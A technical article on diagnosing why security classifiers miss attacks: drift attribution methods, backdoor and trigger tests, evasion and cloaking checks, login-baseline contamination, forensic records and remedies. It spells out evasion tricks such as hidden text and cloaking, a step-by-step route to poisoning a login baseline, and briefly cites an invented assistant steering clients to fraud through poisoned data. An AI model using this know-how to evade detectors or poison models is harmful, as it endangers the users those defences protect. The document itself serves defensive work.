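In one test, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed much of the drop to a change in how the features related to employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which tends to be higher in Maryland. When they added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

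Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the loss more finely, but need to know more. Their method requires a causal graph, which shows which variables influence which. For email, the graph might show that the sender's purpose influences the wording and that both influence where the link goes. Each variable then has a mechanism, the distribution of that variable given its direct causes:

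P(all variables) = product of P(variable | its direct causes)

The method reweights old items to estimate how the model would perform if only some mechanisms had changed to their new form. It does this for every combination of mechanisms and averages each mechanism's effect over all the orders in which they could change. This is the same calculation as in the two-by-two test, with mechanisms in place of the system and data.

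Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal graph is correct, that the data include all its variables, that the mechanisms can change independently and that every new value also had some chance of occurring in the old data. A wholly new kind of attack would violate the last assumption. The graph matters because the same rise in error can have different causes. In one of their examples, a model's error rises by exactly the same amount whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features, but a different mechanism is responsible in each case. Data alone generally cannot show which way the causation runs.

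The researchers tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and applied to hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to patients' ages. The researchers had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew the age distribution differed, but not how much of the increase it should explain. They call the work a proof of concept.

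*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the same approach to medical images. *ShapShift* (2026), a paper on explaining shifts, notes that Zhang's method relies on causal assumptions and that DISDE gives only a coarse division.

The more serious limitation for a security team is that neither method infers intent. Both explain why a given model performs differently on two sets of data, and they would produce the same result whether criminals had moved their links into pictures to beat the filter or to copy a popular invoice.

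They can also classify a fault as a change in the world. In the example from Leest and colleagues, the failed lookup gave zeros to active customers, so a zero no longer reliably indicated an inactive customer. DISDE would count this as a changed relation between features and labels. The team should therefore recompute the features with a working extractor before using either method. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* proposes a graph that covers both the software and the outside world, so a processing step could be one of the mechanisms.

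### Faults that both versions share

Comparing two versions of a classifier reveals only what changed between them. If both learned to treat formal language as a sign that a message is safe, the replay will show no mismatch, and when formal phishing becomes more common, the two-by-two test will show the added misses as entirely a data effect. The tests will miss a backdoor in the same way if it was planted before the team stored the reference copy.

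An independent detector may expose such a defect. It should be trained on different data and labels and use a different feature extractor, because a second model trained on the same emails may have learned the same shortcut. For example, a team could compare a filter that reads the email's text with one that opens its links and examines the pages.

An independent detector doesn't have to be very good to be useful. In the mail service, 50 of the 998,051 unflagged messages are phishing. Suppose the detector catches half of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless messages. A reviewer then has 1,023 messages to read, of which 25 are phishing. A random sample of that size would contain a phishing email only about once in 20 tries. However, a disagreement shows only that the other detector had better evidence, so the team still has to find out why its own classifier lacked it.

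A new test set can show whether a phishing classifier relies on a suspected shortcut, such as informal style. An old test set with few formal emails can't show this, so the team writes pairs of phishing emails that make the same request, one formal and one informal, and runs both through the classifier. If it catches 95 of 100 informal emails but only 25 of their formal counterparts, the difference is due to style.

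To test for a backdoor, the test set must contain the trigger, which the team doesn't know. The best place to look for it is the missed email. The team can copy pieces of that email, such as an odd phrase or an unusual header, into 100 unrelated phishing emails that the classifier normally catches. A piece that gets most of them past the classifier is a working trigger. If no piece does, the trigger may be a combination of features the team didn't try.

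### Tests for evasion

Once replay has made a recent fault unlikely, the team must distinguish drift from evasion. To do so, it can change suspicious content, compare related items, or look at what the victim received.

The team tests suspicious content by removing it or converting it to an ordinary form, then scoring the item again. It might move a link from a picture into the text, replace look-alike foreign letters with normal ones, or unpack a compressed program. If the fake invoice's score rises from 0.77 to 0.90 after the change, the original form of the content caused the miss. The team should also make the same change to some harmless emails, because the invoice's higher score is weak evidence if the edit raises every score.

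The score doesn't show why the sender used that form, so the investigator has to ask what other purpose it serves. An invisible character inside the word "password" is no use to a reader, so if removing it restores the detection, evasion is the likely explanation. A picture link is more ambiguous, but the investigator can compare the fake invoice with genuine ones from the company it imitates. If the company switched to picture links last spring, the criminals may have copied the new design. If genuine invoices still have text links, copying doesn't explain the picture link, and evasion becomes more likely.

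Related variants can show how an item developed. Saul and colleagues mention malware developers who revise their programs until public scanners no longer flag them, so an investigator can search those scanners' records for earlier versions. The investigator then arranges the variants by date, runs them all through the classifier that was in use at the time, and undoes the changes one by one. Evasion is more likely if the changes that lowered the score remain in later versions and have no other use in the program. If they also fix errors or support a new version of Windows, ordinary development could explain them.

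If the team suspects cloaking, it can run the page the victim saw and the scanner's copy through the same classifier. If the victim's page scores 0.97 and the scanner's copy 0.10, the classifier could recognise the attack but never received it. If both score low, the classifier would have missed the page anyway. A copy of the victim's page saved at the time of the attack is better evidence than a new visit, because the site may have changed since.

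### Response to noise

In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) propose a test meant to separate drifted items from adversarial ones. However, the only adversarial items in their experiments were those containing the trigger for a backdoor already in the model. They did not test ordinary evasion, such as cloaking or altered logos.

Their idea is that a backdoored item depends on its trigger, so damage to the trigger should change the model's output sharply. The test works as follows:

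1. Choose a number M of the item's most important features and replace them with values from a random item of one fixed class. The researchers used malicious items for network traffic and harmless ones for Android apps.
2. Record the model's logit for malware, which is its raw output before conversion to a probability.
3. Repeat this many times and take the average, L_M.
4. Calculate the percentage change from the original logit, L_0:

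change = 100 · | (L_M − L_0) / L_0 |

The researchers first tried this on network traffic from ordinary applications and botnets. They poisoned the classifiers by putting a trigger into 5% of the harmless training items, and simulated drift by leaving one application out of training. With Gmail left out and 100 features altered, the average change was about 225% for items with the trigger, 150% for Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for traffic of the kinds used in training.

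When they left out the Tinba botnet instead, items with the trigger still stood out, but the Tinba traffic responded much like familiar traffic. The test can therefore fail to recognise drift. The best threshold for detecting triggers was a change of about 140% to 160%. The Gmail traffic also fell in that range, so the test could easily misclassify some drifted items.

On Android apps, items with the trigger again changed most, and unfamiliar malware came second. The Android classifiers did little better than guessing on the unfamiliar malware, so drift did cause errors there. In the network experiment, the classifiers usually judged the unfamiliar traffic correctly, so that experiment is less representative of drift that causes misses.

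Another weakness of the formula is that even a small change gives a large percentage when the original logit is close to zero. A move from 0.1 to 0.6 is a 500% change, while a move from 5.0 to 5.5 is only 10%. An investigator should therefore also look at the logits. Yudin and colleagues describe their results as preliminary, and a large response to noise is at most a reason to search for a trigger.

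### Results and remaining alternatives

| Test | Result | Cause supported | Remaining alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare recomputed features with logged ones | They differ | Fault in the extractor or a data feed | The replay used information that arrived later |
| Run the reference and deployed versions on the same emails | Only the reference copy catches them | Recent internal fault | A deliberate change, such as a higher threshold |
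| Run the reference copy on old and new data | Recall is lower on the new data | Drift or evasion | Biased labels, or a defect that was already in the reference copy |
| Apply DISDE or Zhang's method | Most of the loss comes from one change in the data | Drift of that kind | Evasion, or a fault that altered the features |
| Run an independent detector on unflagged emails | It catches attacks that both versions miss | Shared defect, such as a shortcut | Ordinary error, or evidence that the classifier was never built to use |
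| Run matched pairs from a fresh test set | Recall depends on an irrelevant cue | Shortcut | A planted backdoor that uses the same cue |
| Copy part of a missed email into other attacks | Most of them now pass | Backdoor | A shortcut that nobody planted |
| Remove or normalise suspicious content | The classifier now catches the email | Evasion, if the content has no other use | Drift, if the sender copied a harmless design |
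| Compare related variants | Changes that lower the score persist and do nothing else | Evasion | Chance, or an automatic tool that alters every copy |
| Fetch the page as the victim saw it | The victim's page scores high and the scanner's copy low | Evasion by cloaking | The site changed between visits, or varies by country or device |
| Add noise to the features | The output changes sharply | Backdoor trigger | Drift, or an original logit close to zero |

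## What is different about login-anomaly detectors?

Phishing and malware classifiers learn from labelled attacks, but a login-anomaly detector mostly learns what normal logins look like, because a thief with a stolen password enters the same password as the owner. The detector builds a baseline of the devices, networks, places and times that are usual for a user or group, then scores each new login by how far it departs from that baseline. Microsoft defines the risk of a login as the probability that the account's authorised owner did not make the request.

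A high score often triggers a request for further proof, such as a code sent to a phone. A missed detection is then an attacker's login that the system accepts without this request.

Login-anomaly detectors have no baseline for new accounts. Microsoft's check for unfamiliar logins stays off for at least five days while it learns a new user's habits, and it may return to this learning mode if the user is inactive for a long time. An investigator should therefore first find out whether the detector was active for the account when the missed login occurred.

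### A score for one login

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, used a score that Freeman and colleagues had published in 2016. For a user u and a login with features x₁ to x_d, it is

S = [ p(x₁) / p(x₁ | u) ] · … · [ p(x_d) / p(x_d | u) ] · p(u | attack) / p(u | legitimate)

Here p(x₁) is the share of all logins that have this feature value, and p(x₁ | u) is the share of the user's legitimate logins that have it. A value that is common overall but rare for this user raises the score. The last factor compares the user's share of attacks with the user's share of legitimate logins. Multiplying the ratios treats the features as independent. Using p(x₁) for the attacker assumes that attackers' networks and devices resemble those of a random user.

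Suppose Maya works at a company with 1,000 employees, makes one in every thousand logins and is as likely a target as anyone else. The last factor is then 1, and the other values might be:

| Feature value | Share of all logins | Share of Maya's logins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office network | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |
| Hotel network | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Laptop | 25% | 95% | 0.26 |
| Tablet | 8% | 0.5% | 16 |
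| Office hours | 70% | 80% | 0.88 |

Maya has never used the hotel network or a tablet. The detector still treats each as a small share of her logins, because a share of zero would mean dividing by zero, which would make every new value infinitely suspicious.

Her usual login, from the office on her laptop during office hours, scores 0.44 × 0.26 × 0.88 ≈ 0.10. With her laptop at the hotel she scores 4.6, with a tablet at the office 6.2, and with a tablet at the hotel 280. If the threshold is 10, the detector accepts a login with one unfamiliar feature but requires a code for a login with two.

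### Few confirmed attacks

Wiefling and colleagues tested this score on logins to a service of the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor between February 2020 and February 2021. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts, of which 12.5 million succeeded. The company's security team identified 87 of the successful logins as account takeovers, about one in 144,000. User baselines also rested on little data, since the median user logged in only twice.

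Because there were so few real takeovers, the researchers also simulated three attackers who knew the victim's password. One logged in from anywhere in the world, another from the victim's country, and the third also imitated the victim's likely location, device and browser. The detector used only the IP address, the browser's user-agent string and details derived from them. The researchers then scored the legitimate logins in order, using the history available at the time of each, to measure how often the system would have asked the real owners for more proof of identity.

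For a typical user with 12 logins in the history, the results were:

| Attackers | Share caught | Median number of logins per request for proof |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, imitating the victim | 99.0% | 4 |
| Simulated, imitating the victim | 99.9% | 1.5 |
| Real takeovers | 78.2% (68 of 87) | 6 |
| Real takeovers | 82.8% (72 of 87) | 1.7 |
| Real takeovers | 89.7% (78 of 87) | 1 |

The system would have had to challenge the typical owner at every login to catch 78 of the 87 real takeovers. On these features, some of the takeovers therefore looked at least as ordinary as the owners' own logins. The single threshold may explain part of this, because scores fall as a user's history grows. A threshold that varied with history length required fewer challenges.

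The 78.2% figure is not a reliable estimate of recall. With 87 cases, the true share could plausibly be from about 68% to 86%. The sample also contains only takeovers that the security team found, and those that nobody noticed may have looked more normal.

The researchers tried using the service's 18.8 million failed logins as a substitute for confirmed attacks. Adding each user's number of failed logins to the score made the real takeovers easier to catch but the simulated attackers harder to tell from account owners. Adding the networks and browsers that appeared in failed attempts made the results worse for all four kinds of attacker. Attackers probably chose popular browsers, so legitimate users of those browsers also received high scores.

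A team has to decide how many login challenges its users will tolerate. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (2026) notes that many proposals for financial services focus on accuracy and give little attention to the costs of fraud, lost opportunities and extra checks. If a team chose its detection threshold to limit challenges to users, a missed detection may be ordinary error.

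### When normal behaviour changes

Travel, new phones and company-wide network changes cause drift in login data. As with changes in harmless mail, false alarms usually rise first, and misses can follow if the team raises the threshold or retrains the detector to accept too much. An outdated baseline can also cause misses directly. If Maya moved from Oslo to Bergen two years ago and Oslo is still in her baseline, a thief's login from Oslo will match it.

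Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, presented a system called OWAD for handling such changes. It works with detectors that train only on normal data, in five steps:

1. It replaces the detector's raw output with a rank. If 80% of known normal items look less normal than a given item, that item gets 0.8.
2. It sorts the ranks of old and new items into bins and measures the difference between the two histograms P and Q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P · log(P / Q).
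3. It mixes the old and new items and splits them at random many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits produce a divergence as large as the real one, it reports a shift.
4. It selects a small set of items that together reproduce the new distribution, with as few new ones as possible. An analyst checks the new items and removes any attacks.
5. It updates the detector on the selected items, with a penalty for changing weights that matter for old behaviour that is still normal.

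The researchers tried OWAD on logs from a Chinese power company's control systems, over 18 weeks from October 2021. They report the number of false alarms on three devices:

| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, no update | Week 18, updated in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No shift found |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

On device B, the number of users and the use of a file transfer service had changed. On device C, a system update had changed the order in which services started. OWAD removed most of the resulting false alarms, but the test could not measure misses because nobody knew which log entries were real attacks.

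Another of their experiments used labelled logs from a supercomputer. In the first test period after training, the unchanged detector raised 2,404 false alarms and missed 135 anomalies. OWAD reduced these to 1,491 and 120. A version of Transcendent adapted for this task reduced false alarms almost as much, to 1,508, but missed 552 anomalies. A team that counted only false alarms would have considered the two updates about equally good.

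Han and colleagues also used 58 days of login events from Los Alamos National Laboratory. On these data, their method had a small advantage over ordinary retraining, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.78 in one test period and 0.81 against 0.77 in a later one. One user logged in to 45 destinations in the first week, 362 in the third and 42 in the fifth. The researchers treat this as a shift in normal behaviour, but the public data don't include the reason for it. An intruder exploring a network might cause a similar jump, so a team should find out what happened before adding the 362 destinations to the baseline.

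A more recent system removes the analyst from this process. In *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025) train a detector on labelled normal and malicious traffic, then let it label new traffic and learn from those labels. They report an F1 up to 11.72% better than OWAD's on network traffic, but they did not test the system on logins. As with automatic relabelling of emails, an attack that the detector labels as normal can end up in the next round of training with that label.

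### Stolen sessions and contaminated baselines

After a successful login, a website gives the browser a session token, a secret string that saves the user from logging in again at every click. *MFAz* (2025) defines session hijacking as an unauthorised person taking over a session that is already active. The thief may not need the password or the code, and the detector may have no new login to score. Microsoft therefore extended its check for unfamiliar logins to session cookies, which browsers use to store such tokens. The check still depends on some visible difference between the thief and the owner.

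*Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) is an official account of stolen sessions at Okta, which manages logins for other organisations. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to support files belonging to 134 customers. Some files contained session tokens, which the intruder used to hijack the sessions of five customers.

Okta began investigating on 29 September but did not notice the suspicious downloads for 14 days. The intruder had opened files from a separate "Files" tab, which created a different type of log event from opening them within a support case. Staff had looked only at events linked to support cases, and found the others after a customer, BeyondTrust, gave them a suspicious network address. Even then, the logs they first received lacked the final hours of the intruder's access.

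Bradbury describes a search by people, not by a machine-learning detector, but a detector that received only the first type of event would have missed the same activity. Okta has since introduced a feature that makes administrators log in again if their network changes. This helps only if the thief's network looks different from the administrator's.

An attacker who can log in repeatedly may also change the baseline. Suppose a thief has Maya's password, imitates her laptop and uses the hotel network. The login scores 4.6, below the threshold of 10, so it passes and the detector adds it to Maya's history. After five such logins among her last 100, the hotel network makes up 5% of her logins, and the network's ratio drops from 20 to 0.4. A login from a tablet at the hotel now scores 5.6 instead of 280, so it passes too.

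An investigator could detect the change by rescoring the tablet login against a stored copy of the old baseline, which would still give it a score of 280. The score would be the same if Maya had started travelling for work, so the investigator also needs her travel records or proof that she made the five earlier logins.

A longer login history reduces the weight of a few false entries but also keeps them in the baseline for longer. Wiefling and colleagues recommend keeping 6 to 12 months of logins when the threshold is strict, because with shorter histories users were asked to prove their identity too often. They did not test the effect of false entries.

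### Missing fields, wrong clocks and merged accounts

Some login records lack fields that a detector needs. Microsoft notes that older login protocols do not supply modern properties such as the client's identifier. As with a lost data feed, the effect depends on what value replaces the missing one. If the detector substitutes the user's last known device, it can miss a thief whose actual device would have been suspicious.

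A wrong time zone can cause a check for impossible travel to miss a suspicious login. *Trackly* (2026) describes a system for monitoring user behaviour that flags two consecutive logins if travelling between them would require a speed above 1,000 km/h. Suppose a thief logs in from New York at 08:00 UTC, and the owner logs in from London, 5,570 km away, an hour later. The implied speed is 5,570 km/h. If the system records New York's local time, 03:00, as UTC, the gap becomes six hours and the speed 928 km/h, so the rule does not flag the logins.

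A third fault merges the login histories of different people. If a database update mistakenly combines the histories of two employees called J. Silva, one in Lisbon and one in Toronto, both cities and both laptops become normal for both accounts. A thief in Toronto can then use the Lisbon account without looking unusual. An investigator would see the number of devices per account jump on the day of the update, and could use the original account numbers to work out which history belonged to whom.

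### A stolen session after a network migration

Suppose that on 1 June Maya's company moves all its traffic to a gateway run by a cloud provider. The detector records which company operates a network, but not the exact address. Before the move, 5% of all logins came from this provider and none of Maya's did, so her first login through the gateway has a network ratio of 50 and scores 11.5. She and many of her colleagues have to enter a code.

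By July, the provider's network accounts for 95% of all logins and 95% of Maya's. Its ratio is now 1, so the network no longer helps to distinguish Maya from the provider's other users. Real products can have similar exceptions. Microsoft's check for atypical travel ignores VPNs, which route traffic through another network, and locations that colleagues regularly use. This prevents many false alarms, but it also helps a thief who appears at one of those locations.

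On 10 July, somebody uses Maya's stolen session during office hours. The log shows the provider's network and Maya's usual type of laptop, so the score is 1 × 0.26 × 0.88 ≈ 0.23. At least four histories would produce this log:

- Widened baseline: the thief happened to rent a server from the same provider. The laptop type matched by chance, which is plausible because a quarter of all logins come from it.
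- Imitation: the thief found out which provider and laptop Maya used and copied both.
- Missing device field: the thief used a tablet, but the gateway removed the device field and the logging software filled in Maya's last known device.
- No sign of theft: a malicious program on Maya's own laptop used the session from there, so every field in the log is correct.

The next table shows what further records would contain in each case.

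| Record | Widened baseline | Imitation | Missing device field | No sign of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact network address | At the provider, but not the company's gateway | At the provider, but not the company's gateway | Either | The company's gateway |
| Original request, before the gateway changed it | Maya's laptop type | Maya's laptop type | Tablet | Maya's laptop type |
| Earlier attempts by the thief | No adjustment towards Maya's habits | Perhaps failed attempts, then a closer match | No adjustment needed | No adjustment needed |
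| Activity log from Maya's laptop | No matching request | No matching request | No matching request | A matching request |

Replaying the session with the baseline from May would not explain the miss, because the stolen session and Maya's own logins through the gateway that day would all score 11.5. A better test keeps the current baseline but separates the company's gateway from the provider's other addresses. If those other addresses account for 5% of all logins and 0.1% of Maya's, a session from one of them scores 11.5, while her own logins through the gateway score about 0.22. This result would show that the network feature was too broad, whether or not the thief chose the provider deliberately.

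The team can fill in the missing device field with the tablet and score the session again. The new score is 14, so the detector would have caught the thief if it had received the right device. As with replaying an email, the team needs the original request, not only the logged features.

The history of attempts is the best evidence of imitation. If the same token first appeared with a different browser and then, after a challenge, with an exact copy of Maya's, the thief probably changed the browser details on purpose. But a thief who learned those details from the stolen files could have matched them on the first try, so there would be no failed attempts in the history.

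An identifier for each session makes these searches easier, because a team can use it to check whether one token was in use at two addresses at once. For tokens that programs use, Okta similarly adds the same identifier to every logged event that results from a given token. Okta's system log keeps events for only 90 days, so a team that wants older ones must have stored them elsewhere.

### When the features contain no sign

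In the fourth history, neither retraining nor a larger model would help as long as the detector receives the same features. For any detector that reads only the recorded features x,

recall − false-positive rate ≤ ½ · Σ | p(x | thief) − p(x | owner) |

where the sum runs over all possible records. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the thieves' records and the owners'. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

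Suppose malicious programs on users' own laptops produce records with the same distribution as the owners' records. The distance between the two distributions is 0, so a detector that challenges 1% of owners can catch at most 1% of these programs. If one program in ten produces a record that no owner would, and the rest still match the owners' distribution, the distance is 0.1 and recall is at most about 11%.

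New features can raise this limit, for example by covering what happens after the login. Microsoft has separate checks for unusual mass access to sensitive files and for mailbox rules that forward, move or delete messages. These would help catch a thief who copied thousands of files, but not one who read two invoices that Maya would have opened anyway.

For a single theft, an investigator can check whether every recorded value was correct and usual for Maya. To show that the features are uninformative about this kind of theft in general, the investigator would need many confirmed cases to compare with ordinary logins. If a new model trained on a handful of thefts fails to separate them from owners' logins, the features may contain no sign of theft, or the model may have had too few examples to find it.

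## How should a team investigate a miss and choose the remedy?

Most of the tests described so far depend on records that a team cannot recreate later. For example, it cannot replay a deleted email or compare a model with an overwritten version. The team therefore has to decide what to store before it has a miss to investigate.

### Records to keep

| Record | What the team can check with it |
|---|---|
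| Raw email, as the filter received it | What evidence the system had to work with |
| Computed features, including values from outside feeds | What the model received |
| Score and verdict | Whether the model judged the email, and how close it came to flagging it |
| Threshold at the time | Whether someone had changed it since testing |
| Versions and hashes of the model, code and settings | Which system made the decision, and whether anyone had altered it |
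| Status of each feed | Whether the outside data were current |
| Fixed set of labelled raw emails | Whether the system still catches attacks that it used to catch |

A hash, a short code computed from a file, is little help if an intruder can replace both the model and its recorded hash. Joint guidance from Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC (2025), and agencies from the United States, Britain and New Zealand therefore recommends digital signatures and a log that lets people add entries but not change old ones. In OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), the industry project CoSAI announced similar guidance on signing models and their records.

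Even a test set of raw emails may not reveal that a feed has stopped working if the test uses archived website ages. To cover that case, the team can send a few harmless emails whose correct feature values are known through the live system every hour.

Storage costs money, but the invented mail service can afford it. If the average email is 75 kilobytes, storing a million emails a day takes 75 gigabytes a day, or about 27 terabytes a year. Storing a thousand four-byte features for each email takes only 4 gigabytes a day.

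Privacy is the tighter limit on the archive, because a thief who broke in would get medical letters, salaries and passwords. The agencies recommend collecting as little data as possible and deleting it securely. Features take up less space than the emails but aren't anonymous, since word counts can reveal what an email was about. Keeping a random 1% of the mail would protect privacy better, but the archive would then contain only about one in a hundred of the missed emails that users report.

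A reasonable compromise is to keep all raw emails for 30 days, and to keep longer only those that somebody has reported or an analyst has found malicious. The team can keep a hash of each email's text and attachments for a year. If a report arrives after three months, the team can use the hash to check whether the recipient's copy has the same content as the email the system scored.

### The order of work

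1. Contain the attack, because the victims need protection whatever the cause turns out to be.
2. Save evidence that will soon disappear.
3. Confirm the label. Most user reports are wrong, so many investigations can end here.
4. Check whether the email reached the model. If a list of trusted senders let it skip the classifier, tests of the model are a waste of time.
5. Check versions, settings and feeds, which takes minutes and may explain everything that follows.
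6. Replay the email to find out which differences changed the verdict.
7. Examine drift and evasion. This takes longest, and a fault can look like either.

The first two steps can conflict. Deleting the phishing emails protects users but destroys evidence, and restarting the filter clears its memory. The team should copy the emails and the filter's memory first if that takes only seconds.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence from an AI system by how quickly it disappears, following an older guide for ordinary computers. The contents of a processor's memory disappear first, followed by the assembled input and network traffic in transit. Logs and changing databases last longer, and stored weights and training data last longest. For a phishing email, the fake website also belongs near the top of the list, since it may be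 gone within hours.

### The payroll email

An employee receives an email at 9:10 on Tuesday asking her to confirm her payroll details on a website that is three days old. The classifier had scored the email 0.73, below the threshold of 0.80, and let it through. She reports it at 10:00, and an analyst soon finds that it contains a long paragraph of white text on a white background, copied from a harmless newsletter. Marketing emails sometimes hide a line of preview text, but not a whole paragraph from someone else's newsletter, so evasion is the obvious explanation.

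The team finds 46 copies of the email, saves one and quarantines the rest. It blocks the link and resets the passwords of three people who had entered them on the fake page. It then saves the page, the logs and the current contents of the feeds, and pauses both automatic retraining and the deletion of old logs.

The page sends passwords to a server that the payroll provider does not own, and the company is not running a phishing exercise, so the label is correct. The log contains a score for the email. The scanner's copy of the page matches what an ordinary browser receives, which makes cloaking unlikely.

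The model, code and threshold are the tested ones, but the website registration database stopped responding at noon on Sunday. Since then, the feature extractor has entered an age of eight years for every website. A fault is now the leading hypothesis, and a replay can test it against the hidden text. On the log-odds scale used earlier, the threshold is 1.39 and the results are:

| Hidden text | Website age | Log-odds | Score | Flagged |
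|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Eight years (as logged) | 1.00 | 0.73 | No |
| Removed | Eight years | 1.30 | 0.79 | No |
| Present | Three days (correct) | 2.20 | 0.90 | Yes |
| Removed | Three days (correct) | 2.50 | 0.92 | Yes |

The dead feed caused the miss. The hidden text was probably an attempt at evasion, but it didn't change the verdict, because the email would have passed without it and the system would have caught the email despite it if the feed had been working. A team that stopped investigating when it found the hidden text would have had a convincing but wrong explanation for the miss.

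The timing could also have misled the team. ASD's ACSC says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. The payroll miss followed an abrupt change, but nobody had attacked the feed. The same guidance lists a switch from miles to kilometres as a possible cause of drift, and that change would also be abrupt.

After repairing the feed at noon on Tuesday, the team replays all the mail from the two days of the failure with the correct website ages. The classifier now flags 858 messages that it had let through, and reviewers find that 260 of them are phishing. The team found all 260 by investigating a single report. Recall had fallen from 95% to 82% during the failure.

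Finally, the team looks for drift and evasion that the fault may have hidden. The repaired system catches 94% of 400 recent phishing emails that an outside supplier collected independently of the filter, with a margin of error of about two points, so any drift is probably small. The team still changes the extractor to ignore text that readers cannot see, because the hidden text lowers the log-odds by 0.30 and would let through emails that would otherwise score between 0.80 and 0.84.

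### Three levels of access

Few investigators could do all of this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access, which would lead to different findings about the payroll email:

| Access | What the investigator has | Example | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, training data and the code that produced the model | The company that built the filter | The dead feed, and no sign of a change in the model |
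| Grey-box | Logs, settings and other records of the system in use, but not the model's internals | A company that runs a model it bought | The dead feed, confirmed by replay |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and timing | A customer of a cloud service | An email with hidden text that the filter passed |

The levels are a simplification, and an investigator may have the weights but not the training data, or some logs but not others.

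Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The assistant's maker traces this with high confidence to poisoned training data. The firm that uses the assistant reaches a partial explanation with medium confidence, and an outside regulator can show only that the behaviour was harmful. Whoever first notices an incident often lacks access to the evidence that best explains it.

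The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their procedure "a first scaffold, not a validated standard", and nobody has tried it on a collection of real investigations. More access does not always bring more certainty, since grey-box access was enough for the payroll email.

### What a customer can find out

A customer of a closed security product can show when the email arrived, that it was malicious and that the product let it through. The customer can also check its own settings, which may include a list of trusted senders or a more lenient policy for some departments.

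The customer can learn a little more by sending test emails. Suppose they send the payroll email to an isolated test account twice, once with the hidden text and once without it, while the feed is still down, and both copies pass. This rules out the obvious explanation, that the hidden text alone decided the verdict, but the customer still has no way to find the actual cause.

The same test on Wednesday would be useless, because the repaired filter would catch both copies. A customer's own report can also spoil the test if the vendor responds by blocking the link. If the test takes only a few minutes, the customer should run it before sending the report.

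Vendors can update their products without telling anyone, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise asking for evidence early. A customer could ask the vendor to:

- keep the logs, feed contents and product version from the time of the miss
- identify the versions of the model, code and rules that judged the email, with their hashes
- give the score and threshold, and state whether the scanner retrieved the linked page
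- list all updates and feed failures in the preceding week
- replay the email through that version and the previous one, using the outside data available at the time
- check whether the product had blocked similar emails sent to other customers
- search the customer's recent mail, after any repair, for other attacks that the product missed

A vendor may refuse some of this to protect trade secrets or other customers' privacy. It could still report whether the replay reproduced the logged score and whether a feed had failed, without handing over the model. If the vendor blames a sophisticated attacker without checking its feeds, it has not ruled out a fault.

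The customer also has to trust that the vendor examined the right version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a timestamped and verifiable link between a result and the exact model, settings and data that produced it. They regard this as a missing capability and know of no standard way for vendors to disclose evidence. For now, a customer's best chance is to put these requests in the contract. ASD's ACSC also suggests requiring vendors to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, although this would not cover undiscovered poisoning.

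### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | A poor match |
|---|---|---|
| Dead feed or broken extractor | Repair it and replay the affected mail | Retraining, which leaves it broken |
| Faulty update, altered weights or wrong threshold | Return to the last tested version | Blocking one sender, while other attacks still pass |
| Drift | Label recent items and retrain, with new features if necessary | Returning to an older model, which has seen even less of the new data |
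| Altered content | Block the campaign and make the extractor undo the trick | Retraining on that campaign's wording, which the attacker can change |
| Cloaking | Change how the scanner visits websites | Retraining on the harmless page that the scanner received |
| Shortcut or wrong labels | Correct the training data and retrain | Lowering the threshold for all mail, which adds false alarms |
| Poisoning or a backdoor | Train a new model on data of known origin | Further training of the same model, which may leave the backdoor in place |
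| Ordinary error | Accept it, or add an independent check | Rebuilding the system after a single miss |

CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2026) includes a sample procedure for suspected poisoning. Blocking a campaign helps whatever caused the miss, but it protects only against that campaign.

The payroll email shows how a remedy that doesn't match the cause can fail or do harm. Returning to last month's model would not have helped, because both versions took website ages from the same failed database. Retraining could have made things worse. If the team had trained a new model only on mail from the two days of the failure, every website in the training data would have been listed as eight years old. A feature that never varies cannot help separate phishing from harmless mail, so the new model would have learned to ignore website age.

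After the feed came back, the new model would still have ignored the age of the payroll website. If its other weights were the same as before, it would have given the email a score of 0.73 again. In practice, the other weights would probably shift to make up some of the loss, and older training data would preserve some of the age feature's influence, but the fault would still have affected the model after the feed was repaired.

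### Retraining when the data change

According to Saul and colleagues, teams usually respond to drift in malware detection by having experts periodically label new samples, adding these to the training data and retraining the classifier. Because labelling is expensive, teams often label only the samples that look least like the old data.

The team also has to decide when to retrain. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, from August 2026, compares classifiers that are never retrained, retrained on every new batch, or retrained only when a detector finds drift. It uses 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, dated 2005 to 2020. Each classifier had to distinguish one family's samples, which changed over time, from a fixed set of another family's samples. The researchers tested all 20 ordered pairs of families.

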